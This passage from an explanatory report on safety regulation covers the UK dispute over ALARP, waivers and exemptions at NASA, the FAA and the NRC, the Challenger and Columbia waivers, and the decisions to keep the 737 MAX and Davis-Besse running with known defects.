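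The method is weakest for rare catastrophes. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and will run for 60 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.06, valued at £120,000. Even with a factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than £1.2 million to rule out the accident. Adding the cost of evacuation and contaminated land would raise the figure greatly, but the result would still depend on a probability that nobody can check against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, let alone 1 in 10 million.

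Errors in a risk analysis can matter more than the risk it estimates. If there is a 1 per cent chance that engineers have missed something that would cause an accident once in 1,000 years, this alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the annual probability of an accident, however much they refine their original estimate. That is 100 times the regulatory focus level for an accident with 100 or more deaths.

In response, ONR expects operators to supplement probability estimates with several independent barriers, so that if one fails another still works, and with cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. When the hazard is large or the risk uncertain, inspectors may give more weight to the hazard itself and less to the estimated likelihood of an accident. Operators of plants that could release a lot of radioactivity should show that such a release is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely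 unlikely. This approach is better than a larger disproportion factor, because a badly wrong risk estimate may still be far too low after it is multiplied by 10. Deciding how many barriers are enough still takes judgement. AI developers have even less accident data, and mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do.

### The dispute over ALARP in Britain

Fingleton's review was the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the prime minister had set up to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. It argues that regulators and companies apply ALARP in a way that only makes requirements stricter, because they concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". A company often finds it cheaper to add another precaution than to argue with an inspector, and inspectors may then expect the same precaution from the next company as good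 practice.

The clearest example is the target for public radiation exposure during normal operation. ONR took HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million and combined it with the standard assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, each millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so a risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. Fingleton considers the target far too strict. The comparison with natural radiation shows how small the avoidable dose is, but it doesn't prove that the target is too strict, because a natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

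The review also describes the British assessment of a Japanese reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The designers added expensive filters that reduced emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means 0.0001 mSv a year, each person's yearly risk fell by about 5 in a billion. For 10,000 people over 60 years, this would prevent 0.003 deaths, a benefit worth £6,000. Even multiplied by 10, that would justify spending only £60,000. During the same assessment, an inspector questioned the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a rule from Sizewell B that loads could be lifted no higher than 30 centimetres. One proposed solution needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

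These cases are good evidence that people have applied ALARP badly, but weaker evidence that the law is at fault, since the calculation above uses the existing test and still rules the filters out. Fingleton also credits the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, with saving about £94 million and nine months under the existing law by defending a proportionate approach to earthquake protection. The review does not directly cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to protect people who spoke openly, so outsiders cannot easily tell how typical the cases are.

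The taskforce nevertheless recommended changing the legal test from "grossly disproportionate" to "proportionate". In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. If a proportionate cost meant one no greater than the benefit, the most the factory would have to spend would fall from £720,000 to £240,000. The taskforce's list of relevant factors goes beyond cost and benefit, and includes whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity altogether. Nail notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that the recommendation has important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

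Another recommendation was that regulators should presume a broadly acceptable risk to be ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons to think otherwise. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* similarly argues that one line of justification should be enough for such risks. This would save a lot of paperwork, but a small risk to each person can still be worth reducing if it affects many people. A 1 in a million yearly risk to 10,000 people over 50 years means 0.5 expected deaths. A £10,000 repair that halved the risk would prevent 0.25 expected deaths, worth £500,000, but a one-line justification might omit it.

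The taskforce's broadest argument is about the harm caused by not building nuclear power stations. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and notes that burning gas also harms health. An inspector cannot count these benefits when deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile, even though a delay that keeps gas plants running can cause deaths. But the benefits come from the whole power station, so they should count against a precaution only to the extent that the precaution delays the station or stops it being built. Otherwise the operator of a sufficiently useful plant could refuse almost any precaution.

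In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the UK government accepted the criticism of excessive caution and promised to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law while maintaining the protection of workers and the public, but did not adopt the taskforce's wording on proportionality. It also planned an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June, but ruled out changes to the legal dose limits, the radiation model and HSE's framework. The government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* advises the industry on applying the existing duties, including how to seek a second opinion.

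ONR published its draft principles in July, before it had the panel's findings. ONR (2026) proposes that inspectors should not seek improvements where public exposure in normal operation is below 0.1 mSv a year, up from 0.02 mSv. On the standard radiation model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the level HSE called broadly acceptable. ONR bases the new figure on likely doses around nuclear sites, the accuracy of measurements and existing legal duties, and does not cite a new estimate of harm. Fingleton had criticised the 2006 edition on similar grounds, saying that it lowered the dose targets because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

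The wider programme is behind schedule. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). By 30 September the government's clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It has published a policy stating that good practice is not prescribed in law, and *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that it has also revised its safety case guidance to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments.

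Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the premise of the reforms. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government is relying on assumption, playing down safety risks and denying that there are trade-offs. They also suspect that pressure to sustain Britain's nuclear submarine industry lies behind the policy. Their criticism about trade-offs is partly justified, because moving from gross disproportion to simple proportionality would make some compulsory precautions optional. It is weaker against relaxing targets for tiny routine doses, where the possible harm is small even on the cautious standard model. There is no comparably reassuring calculation for severe accidents, and the draft leaves the basic safety level for 100 or more deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year.

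## Waivers and exemptions from safety requirements

Engineers control most dangers through specific requirements, such as how much pressure a tank must withstand or how long a wall must hold back a fire. When a system fails to meet a requirement and its managers want to use it anyway, they need a waiver from someone with authority over that requirement.

Whether a system needs a waiver is a fact that other people can check, whereas a decision to accept a hazard starts from an estimate of the danger. Managers may persuade themselves that a risk is too small to need a signature, but they will struggle to argue that a tank meets a standard when it failed the test. So a requirement can force a decision even when nobody knows how large the risk is. However, it covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, and a person who grants a waiver may focus on the wording of the rule and forget the danger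 behind it.

### One request at NASA

NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), a set of training slides, uses a pressure vessel as its example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose NASA requires every tank to withstand 1.5 times its highest working pressure, and a project using an unfamiliar type of tank sets itself a stricter factor of 1.75. If the project later switches to an ordinary metal tank, it can drop the extra margin on its own authority and tell the next level of management. But if the metal tank withstands only 1.4 times that pressure, the project does not meet NASA's requirement and needs agreement from outside the project.

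Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), the project manager starts with a written request that names the requirement, explains why the project cannot or should not meet it, and states how the risk to the crew, the public, workers and valuable property would change. The manager must also describe what the project will do instead to manage the risk, and state whether and when the project will comply. If people could be hurt, those who will face the danger must formally agree, or their official representative and supervisors must agree for them.

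The request then goes to the project's technical authority, who obtains a decision from whoever owns the requirement. NASA's *Waiver FAQ's* explains that the people who set a requirement best understand why it exists, and that waiver requests can show them that it needs rewriting. The project's own technical authority now makes many of these decisions. NASA's head of safety keeps the authority to waive certain rules, including those for crewed spacecraft and for launches with nuclear material. If the answer is no, the manager can accept the refusal, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

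The next level of management also has to know about the request, because someone there may be relying on the requirement. An engineer who calculates the risk of the whole spacecraft may have assumed that every tank meets the 1.5 factor. A waiver agreed lower down would make that calculation wrong without the engineer knowing.

After the technical authority approves the request, a manager senior to the person who made it must separately accept the added risk before the project can use the tank. Under NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), the technical authority's approval means only that the request is within NASA's policy. The file includes any concerns reviewers raised and a plan with dates or milestones for meeting the requirement or reducing the risk. Headquarters receives a copy within ten days of the final signature. When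 work cannot wait, the senior safety and management officials on site can sign a waiver for a limited period, and the usual officials review it as soon as they can.

NASA treats any waiver that affects safety as a risk acceptance, whatever its label, and the same rule applies when a project rewrites the requirement. Otherwise the manager could avoid needing a waiver by changing a required 1.5 to 1.4. According to the 2007 slides, reasons such as "It's too hard, expensive, or time consuming; I don't like it; I missed it" also do not justify declaring that a requirement does not apply.

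### Exemptions from the law

NASA can waive its own requirements, and federal agencies can similarly waive some safeguards for the AI they use. But NASA cannot waive federal law. Only the regulator responsible for a legal rule can grant an exemption from it.

The FAA's procedure for granting exemptions is in Part 11 of its regulations. An airline or manufacturer must explain why an exemption would benefit the public as a whole. It must also explain why the exemption would not harm safety, or how it would keep people at least as safe as the rule does. The FAA normally publishes a summary of the request and usually allows 20 days for comments. It can skip this step, for example, when it has already granted an identical request.

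The NRC's test for exempting nuclear plants from its rules allows some added risk. The 1985 version of section 50.12 of its regulations requires an exemption to be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national security. The applicant must also show "special circumstances". These exist, for instance, if the rule would not serve its purpose at that plant, if compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it wrote the rule, or if the plant needs only temporary relief and has tried in good faith to comply.

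Enforcement discretion is a faster route. A reactor's licence may require it to shut down within hours if workers cannot repair a safety pump in time. A hurried shutdown has its own risks, so NRC staff may agree by telephone not to enforce the requirement for a short period. The operator must show that this would cause no net increase in radiological risk, and the paperwork follows within days. The operator is still breaking the requirement, and the NRC can later penalise it for whatever led to the problem.

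| | FAA exemption | NRC exemption | NRC enforcement discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | No harm to safety, or at least equal safety | No undue risk | No net increase in radiological risk |
| Other test | Benefit to the public as a whole | Special circumstances | An urgent need, such as avoiding an unnecessary shutdown |
| Effect on the rule | It no longer binds the holder, within stated limits | It no longer binds the holder, within stated limits | It still binds the operator, but the NRC does not enforce it for a time |
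| When the public usually learns of it | Before the decision | When the NRC publishes the decision | After the decision |

These tests give a company little reason to estimate how much a waiver might reduce safety, because the company has to argue that safety will not suffer. NASA asks directly for the change in risk on its form, which makes a waiver's effect on safety clearer, but its procedure has no stage for public comment.

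Public notice of an exemption request can change its outcome. In 2023 Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for its 737 MAX 7, then not yet in service. The system that keeps ice off the engine inlets could overheat them in dry air and cause pieces to break off. The exemption would have run until May 2026 while Boeing designed a permanent fix, and pilots would have had to limit use of the system in dry air to five minutes. A pilots' union and a US senator objected to relying on pilots to remember the limit. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, Boeing withdrew the request.

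In 2007 the NRC exempted the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York City from part of a fire rule without inviting public comment. The rule required insulation that would protect certain electrical cables for an hour, but the NRC accepted 24 minutes in one area and 30 in another. In *Brodsky v Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered the NRC either to invite public comment or to explain why it had not. The order concerned how the NRC made its decision, and the court did not find the insulation unsafe.

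The five-minute limit on the MAX 7 is a compensating measure, a precaution required as a condition of a waiver or exemption. A common one at nuclear plants is a fire watch, in which a worker patrols an area with inadequate fire protection. Such measures often depend on people acting correctly every time, so they are better suited to short periods than long ones. GAO reported in 2008 that some reactors had relied on fire watches for extended periods instead of making repairs, and that the NRC had no comprehensive database showing which plants were doing so.

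An expiry date limits this drift, because the holder must comply or justify the gap again. It also prevents a waiver from spreading to uses that nobody assessed. NASA's software handbook notes that waivers are not permanent, because later missions may reuse the software or give it a more critical role. But an expiry date achieves little if officials renew the waiver without reviewing it.

### Challenger

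The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, found that NASA had twice allowed flights to continue despite formal warnings about the boosters' seals.

Each joint had two rubber rings, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first failed. Tests showed that the joint could open slightly under pressure and leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982 NASA listed the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure would destroy the shuttle. The joint therefore violated NASA's own requirement for a backup, which NASA waived in March 1983.

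In April 1985, hot gas burned through the first ring in a different booster joint, near the nozzle, and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint, which blocks further flights until someone resolves the problem or formally justifies flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row, on the grounds that the seals still had enough margin. The commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, although work on a better joint continued.

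Mulloy had imposed the constraint and agreed to every waiver of it, so NASA's later principle that a requirement's owner must agree to a waiver would not have stopped them. NASA's rule about informing the next level might have stopped them, because the officials above Mulloy would at least have had to decide whether they were content with the waivers.

On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, joined a teleconference with NASA about the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. Cold rubber springs back into shape more slowly, so the rings might not seal in time. The engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53 °F (12 °C). That was the ring temperature on the coldest flight so far, when more gas had leaked past the first ring than on any other flight. Mulloy pointed out that gas had also leaked on a warm flight, and objected to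 a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, although the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson had argued against it. When the call resumed, Thiokol gave NASA the new recommendation, and one of the managers signed it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

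The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion of temperature left out the flights without ring damage. The commission included every flight and found damage on three of the 20 at 66 °F or above and on all four at 63 °F or below. The waivers had not revealed this pattern either, because each one concerned whether the next flight could go ahead and nobody had to compare all the flights.

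### Columbia's waivers and the falling foam

After Challenger, NASA reviewed its critical parts, but waivers remained routine. By the time of the Columbia accident in 2003, 3,233 waivers covered about 77 per cent of the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Many had gone ten years without review, perhaps partly because of the workload. If each waiver took four hours to review properly, one engineer would need more than six years of full-time work to review them all. When most critical parts have waivers, managers cannot use waivers to identify the parts that need special attention.

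NASA's handling of the fuel-tank foam that destroyed the shuttle Columbia shows that people can also set aside a requirement without clearly deciding to. The shuttle's specifications said that the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the vehicle or its crew. On the first flight, in 1981, debris caused enough damage that NASA replaced more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Foam continued to come off on later flights, but the shuttles kept landing, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. The board that investigated the accident found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable images.

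Paperwork helped make this seem normal. In 1992 a large piece broke off the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia, and NASA classed the loss as an accepted risk. After another piece struck a booster in October 2002, managers asked for a study rather than classing the strike as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required them to resolve or justify the problem before flying again. The study's deadline slipped until after Columbia's mission. The requirement never changed, but managers no longer treated a breach of it as a reason to stop flying.

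The board recommended making an independent technical authority responsible for the requirements and every waiver to them, so that people under pressure to launch would no longer decide on waivers.

### Normalised deviance and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this pattern its best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. In Vaughan's account, engineers saw unexpected damage, formally recognised a higher risk, studied the evidence, and decided that the risk was acceptable. After the shuttle flew safely, they came to expect that damage, and only worse damage would alarm them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each step looked reasonable to the people who took it, but an outsider comparing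 the last step with the original design would have been shocked.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers commission, had described part of the same reasoning. By one measure, heat had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and NASA claimed a safety factor of three because the ring would survive until the damage was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers never intended the rings to burn at all, so any damage showed that something was wrong.

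Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. In his view, the engineers saw the danger and managers with different interests overruled them. The teleconference supports this view, as does a July 1985 memo in which Boisjoly warned that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. Vaughan answers that the same engineers had supported earlier launches with damaged rings, and that their case that night looked weak by NASA's usual standards. This explains why managers could dismiss the warning, but not why Thiokol's managers made the final decision without the engineers.

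Hindsight can also make the idea of normalised deviance seem more predictive than it is. Engineers often discover that an original limit was too cautious and are right to relax it, and people call this normalised deviance only if an accident follows. A useful test is whether the engineers understand why the system behaves as it does. A team has a reason to change the limit if it has found the cause of the damage and shown how far the damage can go, but not if it mainly knows that the last flight landed.

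Both explanations fit part of the record, but they call for different remedies. If power is the problem, someone outside the project should have to agree to each waiver. If expectations have drifted, an outsider helps only if their own expectations haven't, so reviewers should compare the system with the original requirement and not just with the last waiver. The Columbia accident suggests that NASA needed both remedies, since managers had grown used to falling foam and had turned down the engineers' request for images.

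### Military flights near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Because of security concerns, the helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026). The FAA and the Department of Defense then agreed that military aircraft in the area would broadcast their positions, AIN (2025) reported.

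In December 2025 Congress passed a different rule as Section 373 of the annual defence bill, now in the U.S. Code's *Aircraft safety* provisions. It bars military helicopters from training in the area unless they warn nearby commercial aircraft in a way that works with those aircraft's collision-avoidance systems. The head of a military service can waive this in coordination with the Secretary of Transportation. According to Roll Call, they must determine that the waiver is in the interest of national security and that a particular kind of risk assessment has been done.

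Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, called the provision "a safety whitewash", according to Michigan Public's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025). One objection was that it did not require ADS-B Out. Another was that the airliners' collision-avoidance system suppresses alerts at low altitude to avoid false alarms during landing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*. The two aircraft had collided at about 300 feet. Homendy argued that the Army could therefore train under conditions much like those before the crash.

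This objection applies even if nobody ever uses the waiver. A helicopter could meet the new requirement and still be hard for an airliner's crew to detect at the height where the collision happened. Counting waivers would not reveal the problem, because a weak requirement leads to few waivers.

The waiver test is weak too. According to Roll Call, officials must have a risk assessment, but it does not have to show that the flight would be as safe as the rule intended. The FAA requires airlines seeking an exemption to show this. Security concerns can justify letting some military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position, but this is harder to justify for routine training beside a busy airport. Congress also bypassed the FAA, which knew the airspace best. AIN's *Bedford Vows Continued Vigilance Regardless of NDAA* (2025) reports that the agency learned of the provision only about a week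 before its administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified about it, although it would normally have had advance notice.

The provision became law on 18 December 2025. The House and Senate passed separate bills on the NTSB's recommendations. In November 2026 their negotiators agreed on equipment for civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the rules for military aircraft by early December.

The new law did not restart the Army's helicopter training flights near Reagan National. The FAA had suspended them in May 2025, after another Black Hawk caused airliners to abandon their landings (Ryan, *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National*, 2026). The Army planned to resume them in December 2026 but postponed them until January after lawmakers and the NTSB objected (Ryan, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, 2026). Don Beyer, the local congressman, said the FAA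 had given assurances that the decision belonged solely to its administrator and the Secretary of Transportation (ARLnow, *Beyer Statement on Proposal to Resume Army Helicopter Training Flights Near DCA*, 2026).

It was unclear whether the Army had asked. Army officials told Beyer's office in November they were waiting for the FAA's answer, but the FAA said it had received no formal request. Bedford repeated the FAA's account to Congress on 1 December and said the agency would carry out a safety review once a request arrived.

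## Continuing to operate with a known defect

Engineers who find a danger in a new system can hold it back until they have dealt with the problem. If the system is already in service, somebody has to choose between stopping it at once and running it until a repair is ready. Stopping costs money and can itself cause harm, for instance if a hospital relies on the system, but carrying on exposes people to the danger until the repair is done. Unlike a new system that hasn't been released, one already in service keeps running if nobody acts. The Osprey flew for years with its suspect gears, and the NRC can use its enforcement discretion to allow something similar for short periods.

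### Expected harm before the repair

Regulators can estimate the harm from waiting by multiplying the accident rate by the amount of use and by the time until the repair. The FAA calls its version the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. A revised edition of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* went out for public comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the formula amounts to:

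expected deaths = faults per flight hour × fleet flight hours per day × days until the repair × chance that a fault causes a crash × deaths per crash.

Suppose a sensor fails once per million flight hours in a fleet of 200 aircraft, each of which flies 10 hours a day. One crew in 50 loses control after the failure, and a crash kills all 150 people aboard. If the repair takes 300 days, the expected number of deaths is

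0.000001 × 2,000 × 300 × 0.02 × 150 = 1.8.

Over 30 years the total would be about 66, so the airlines have to repair the sensor. The formula also shows how long they can take. Under the draft handbook, expected deaths during the repair period should normally stay below three for aircraft of this size, or below one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident.

| Crews who lose control | Expected deaths in 300 days | Chance of a crash in 300 days | Days until three expected deaths | Days until one expected death |
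|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.8 | 1.2% | 500 | 167 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 6% | 100 | 33 |

With 150 people aboard, three expected deaths means a 1 in 50 chance of losing everyone on one aircraft and a 49 in 50 chance that nobody dies. Most decisions to accept such a risk, including many bad ones, will therefore look right afterwards.

A fleet total can also be low even when some flights are very dangerous, if only a few aircraft have the defect. The draft therefore adds that airliners should not carry passengers for any period if the risk of death for each person aboard exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. None of these figures binds the FAA, whose review boards can consider other factors.

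The least certain input to the formula is often how people will respond. Under the draft, engineers should use their best estimate rather than a deliberately cautious one, because exaggerated risks can draw staff away from worse problems. That makes sense for ranking hundreds of defects. For a single defect that could destroy an aircraft, the range of possible results matters more, and the draft recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for the uncertain inputs. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) pointed out that the earlier guidance did not explain what decision-makers should do with such uncertainty.

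### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had sent wrong data to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after this crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it warned of "possible impact with terrain" and referred pilots to existing procedures (House Transportation Committee briefing, 2019). By then the FAA had decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS.

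The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes the TARAM analysis that FAA staff prepared on 3 December. The staff assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. Even on that assumption, and with the directive in force, they projected that a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years if nobody fixed the software. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected a fix by July 2019.

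The forecast of 15 crashes assumed that the fleet would never be repaired, so it overstates the risk the FAA chose to take. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At Boeing's delivery rate, an average of about 390 aircraft would have been in service over the seven months until July, for a total of about 230 aircraft-years. As a rough estimate, that gives a 1 in 40 chance of another crash before the fix, and between four and five expected deaths. The forecast probably implies a higher crash rate than this, because the fleet would have taken years to grow to 4,800 and the same number of crashes would have come from less flying.

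That estimate also assumes that one in 100 pilots would respond wrongly. If one in 10 did, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 1 in 5. Some evidence suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

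The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA did not answer the committee's question about who else knew. In February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in five months, bringing the fleet to 387.

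On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. MCAS had again pushed the nose down. China, Britain and many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days, but on 12 March the head of the FAA said its review provided no basis for grounding it. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA engineers had suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. The December forecast implies a chance of about 1 in 150 for the same fleet and period. Officials did not put the new estimate through managerial review because they lacked detailed flight data. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

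### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 engineers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough round a nozzle, pressure could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, so FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

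The evidence against waiting was substantial. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) notes that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably did too. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage from that part of the reactor. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down.

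NRC staff instead applied Regulatory Guide 1.174, the guide for changes to existing plants. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the guide's five safety principles, and they later doubted that it met even that one. They drafted an order to shut down the plant, which went to the agency's leadership on 21 November.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it 7 °F cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", since slightly cooler water would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. Other staff thought the operator would reduce the risk considerably, but the NRC later learned that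 the operator would also have other duties.

The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50 a year, and FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage a year, which roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. For the seven weeks, the NRC calculated a chance of about 1 in 200,000.

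The yearly figure was more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a change, and the seven-week figure was ten times the agency's separate guideline for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical requirements. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had not calculated the uncertainty in its estimate, and they thought this uncertainty would have been large enough to make the result of questionable value. They also faulted the estimate for leaving out corrosion from the boric acid in the cooling water. The NRC staff believed that any leaking water would flash into steam and leave the acid dry and harmless.

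FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February 2002. On 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not restart until 2004.

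In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it was worried about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC rejected this finding. GAO could neither confirm nor refute it, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision. Some officials said they had relied on the risk estimate, while another reported ignoring it and still recommending that the NRC accept the delay.

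### The regulators' defence, without hindsight

A fair test of each decision is based on what the regulator knew, or could easily have worked out, at the time. The second crash and the cavity do not prove that either decision was wrong, because a careful regulator can accept a small risk and be unlucky. The cavity had also probably been growing for years, so a shutdown in December would have revealed much the same damage seven weeks earlier.

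At a hearing in December 2019, the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the decision by saying that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He undermined this defence in later written answers, where he said that the FAA knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Bahrami argued more convincingly that pilots are part of an aircraft's safety system and that Boeing had started on the redesign at once. HSToday reported that the inspector general also found the FAA's steps after the accidents to be in line with its procedures, which leave much to engineers' judgement.

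But the FAA could have checked the forecast against the aircraft's record. It had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and Boeing had delivered about 240 by the first crash. Even if all of them had been in service since certification, they would have flown only 380 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that time was at most about 1 in 25. The Lion Air crash happened before the FAA warned pilots, so the forecast would still be plausible if the warning had made crashes about 25 times rarer, or if the first crash had been very bad luck. Either was possible, but the FAA had too little evidence to treat the pilots' response as settled. The National Academies' review later urged it to start measuring how crews perform, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

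The FAA also had options between grounding the fleet and relying on a written warning, such as halting deliveries or requiring simulator training. Both would have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS from written material alone, and told the FAA that the system did not affect flight safety.

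The NRC's chairman argued in a letter that staff had prepared the Davis-Besse order only in case they needed it, and that the February date made it unnecessary (NRC, 2003). That explains why a draft existed. The compromise also roughly halved the extra running time that FirstEnergy had requested. However, GAO found no analysis showing that the plant, which had failed four safety principles in September, satisfied them in December. NRC officials added that they had allowed higher temporary risks elsewhere, but consistency with past practice does not show that the practice was safe. Seven more weeks of operation may have been defensible, but GAO could not judge this without a record of the NRC's reasons.

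In both cases, the company that would lose money by stopping supplied part of the argument for continuing. Regulators needed its technical knowledge, but they could have checked its figures more rigorously. They also waited for evidence of danger when they could have required the company to show that continuing was safe. The Columbia board had criticised NASA for reversing the burden of proof in the same way.

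The people at risk saw little of this reasoning. Airlines and pilots received the FAA's warning, but passengers could not know about the forecast when they chose a flight. The NRC memo that accompanied the draft order was marked not to be made public without approval, and the agency took a year to send FirstEnergy its written assessment.

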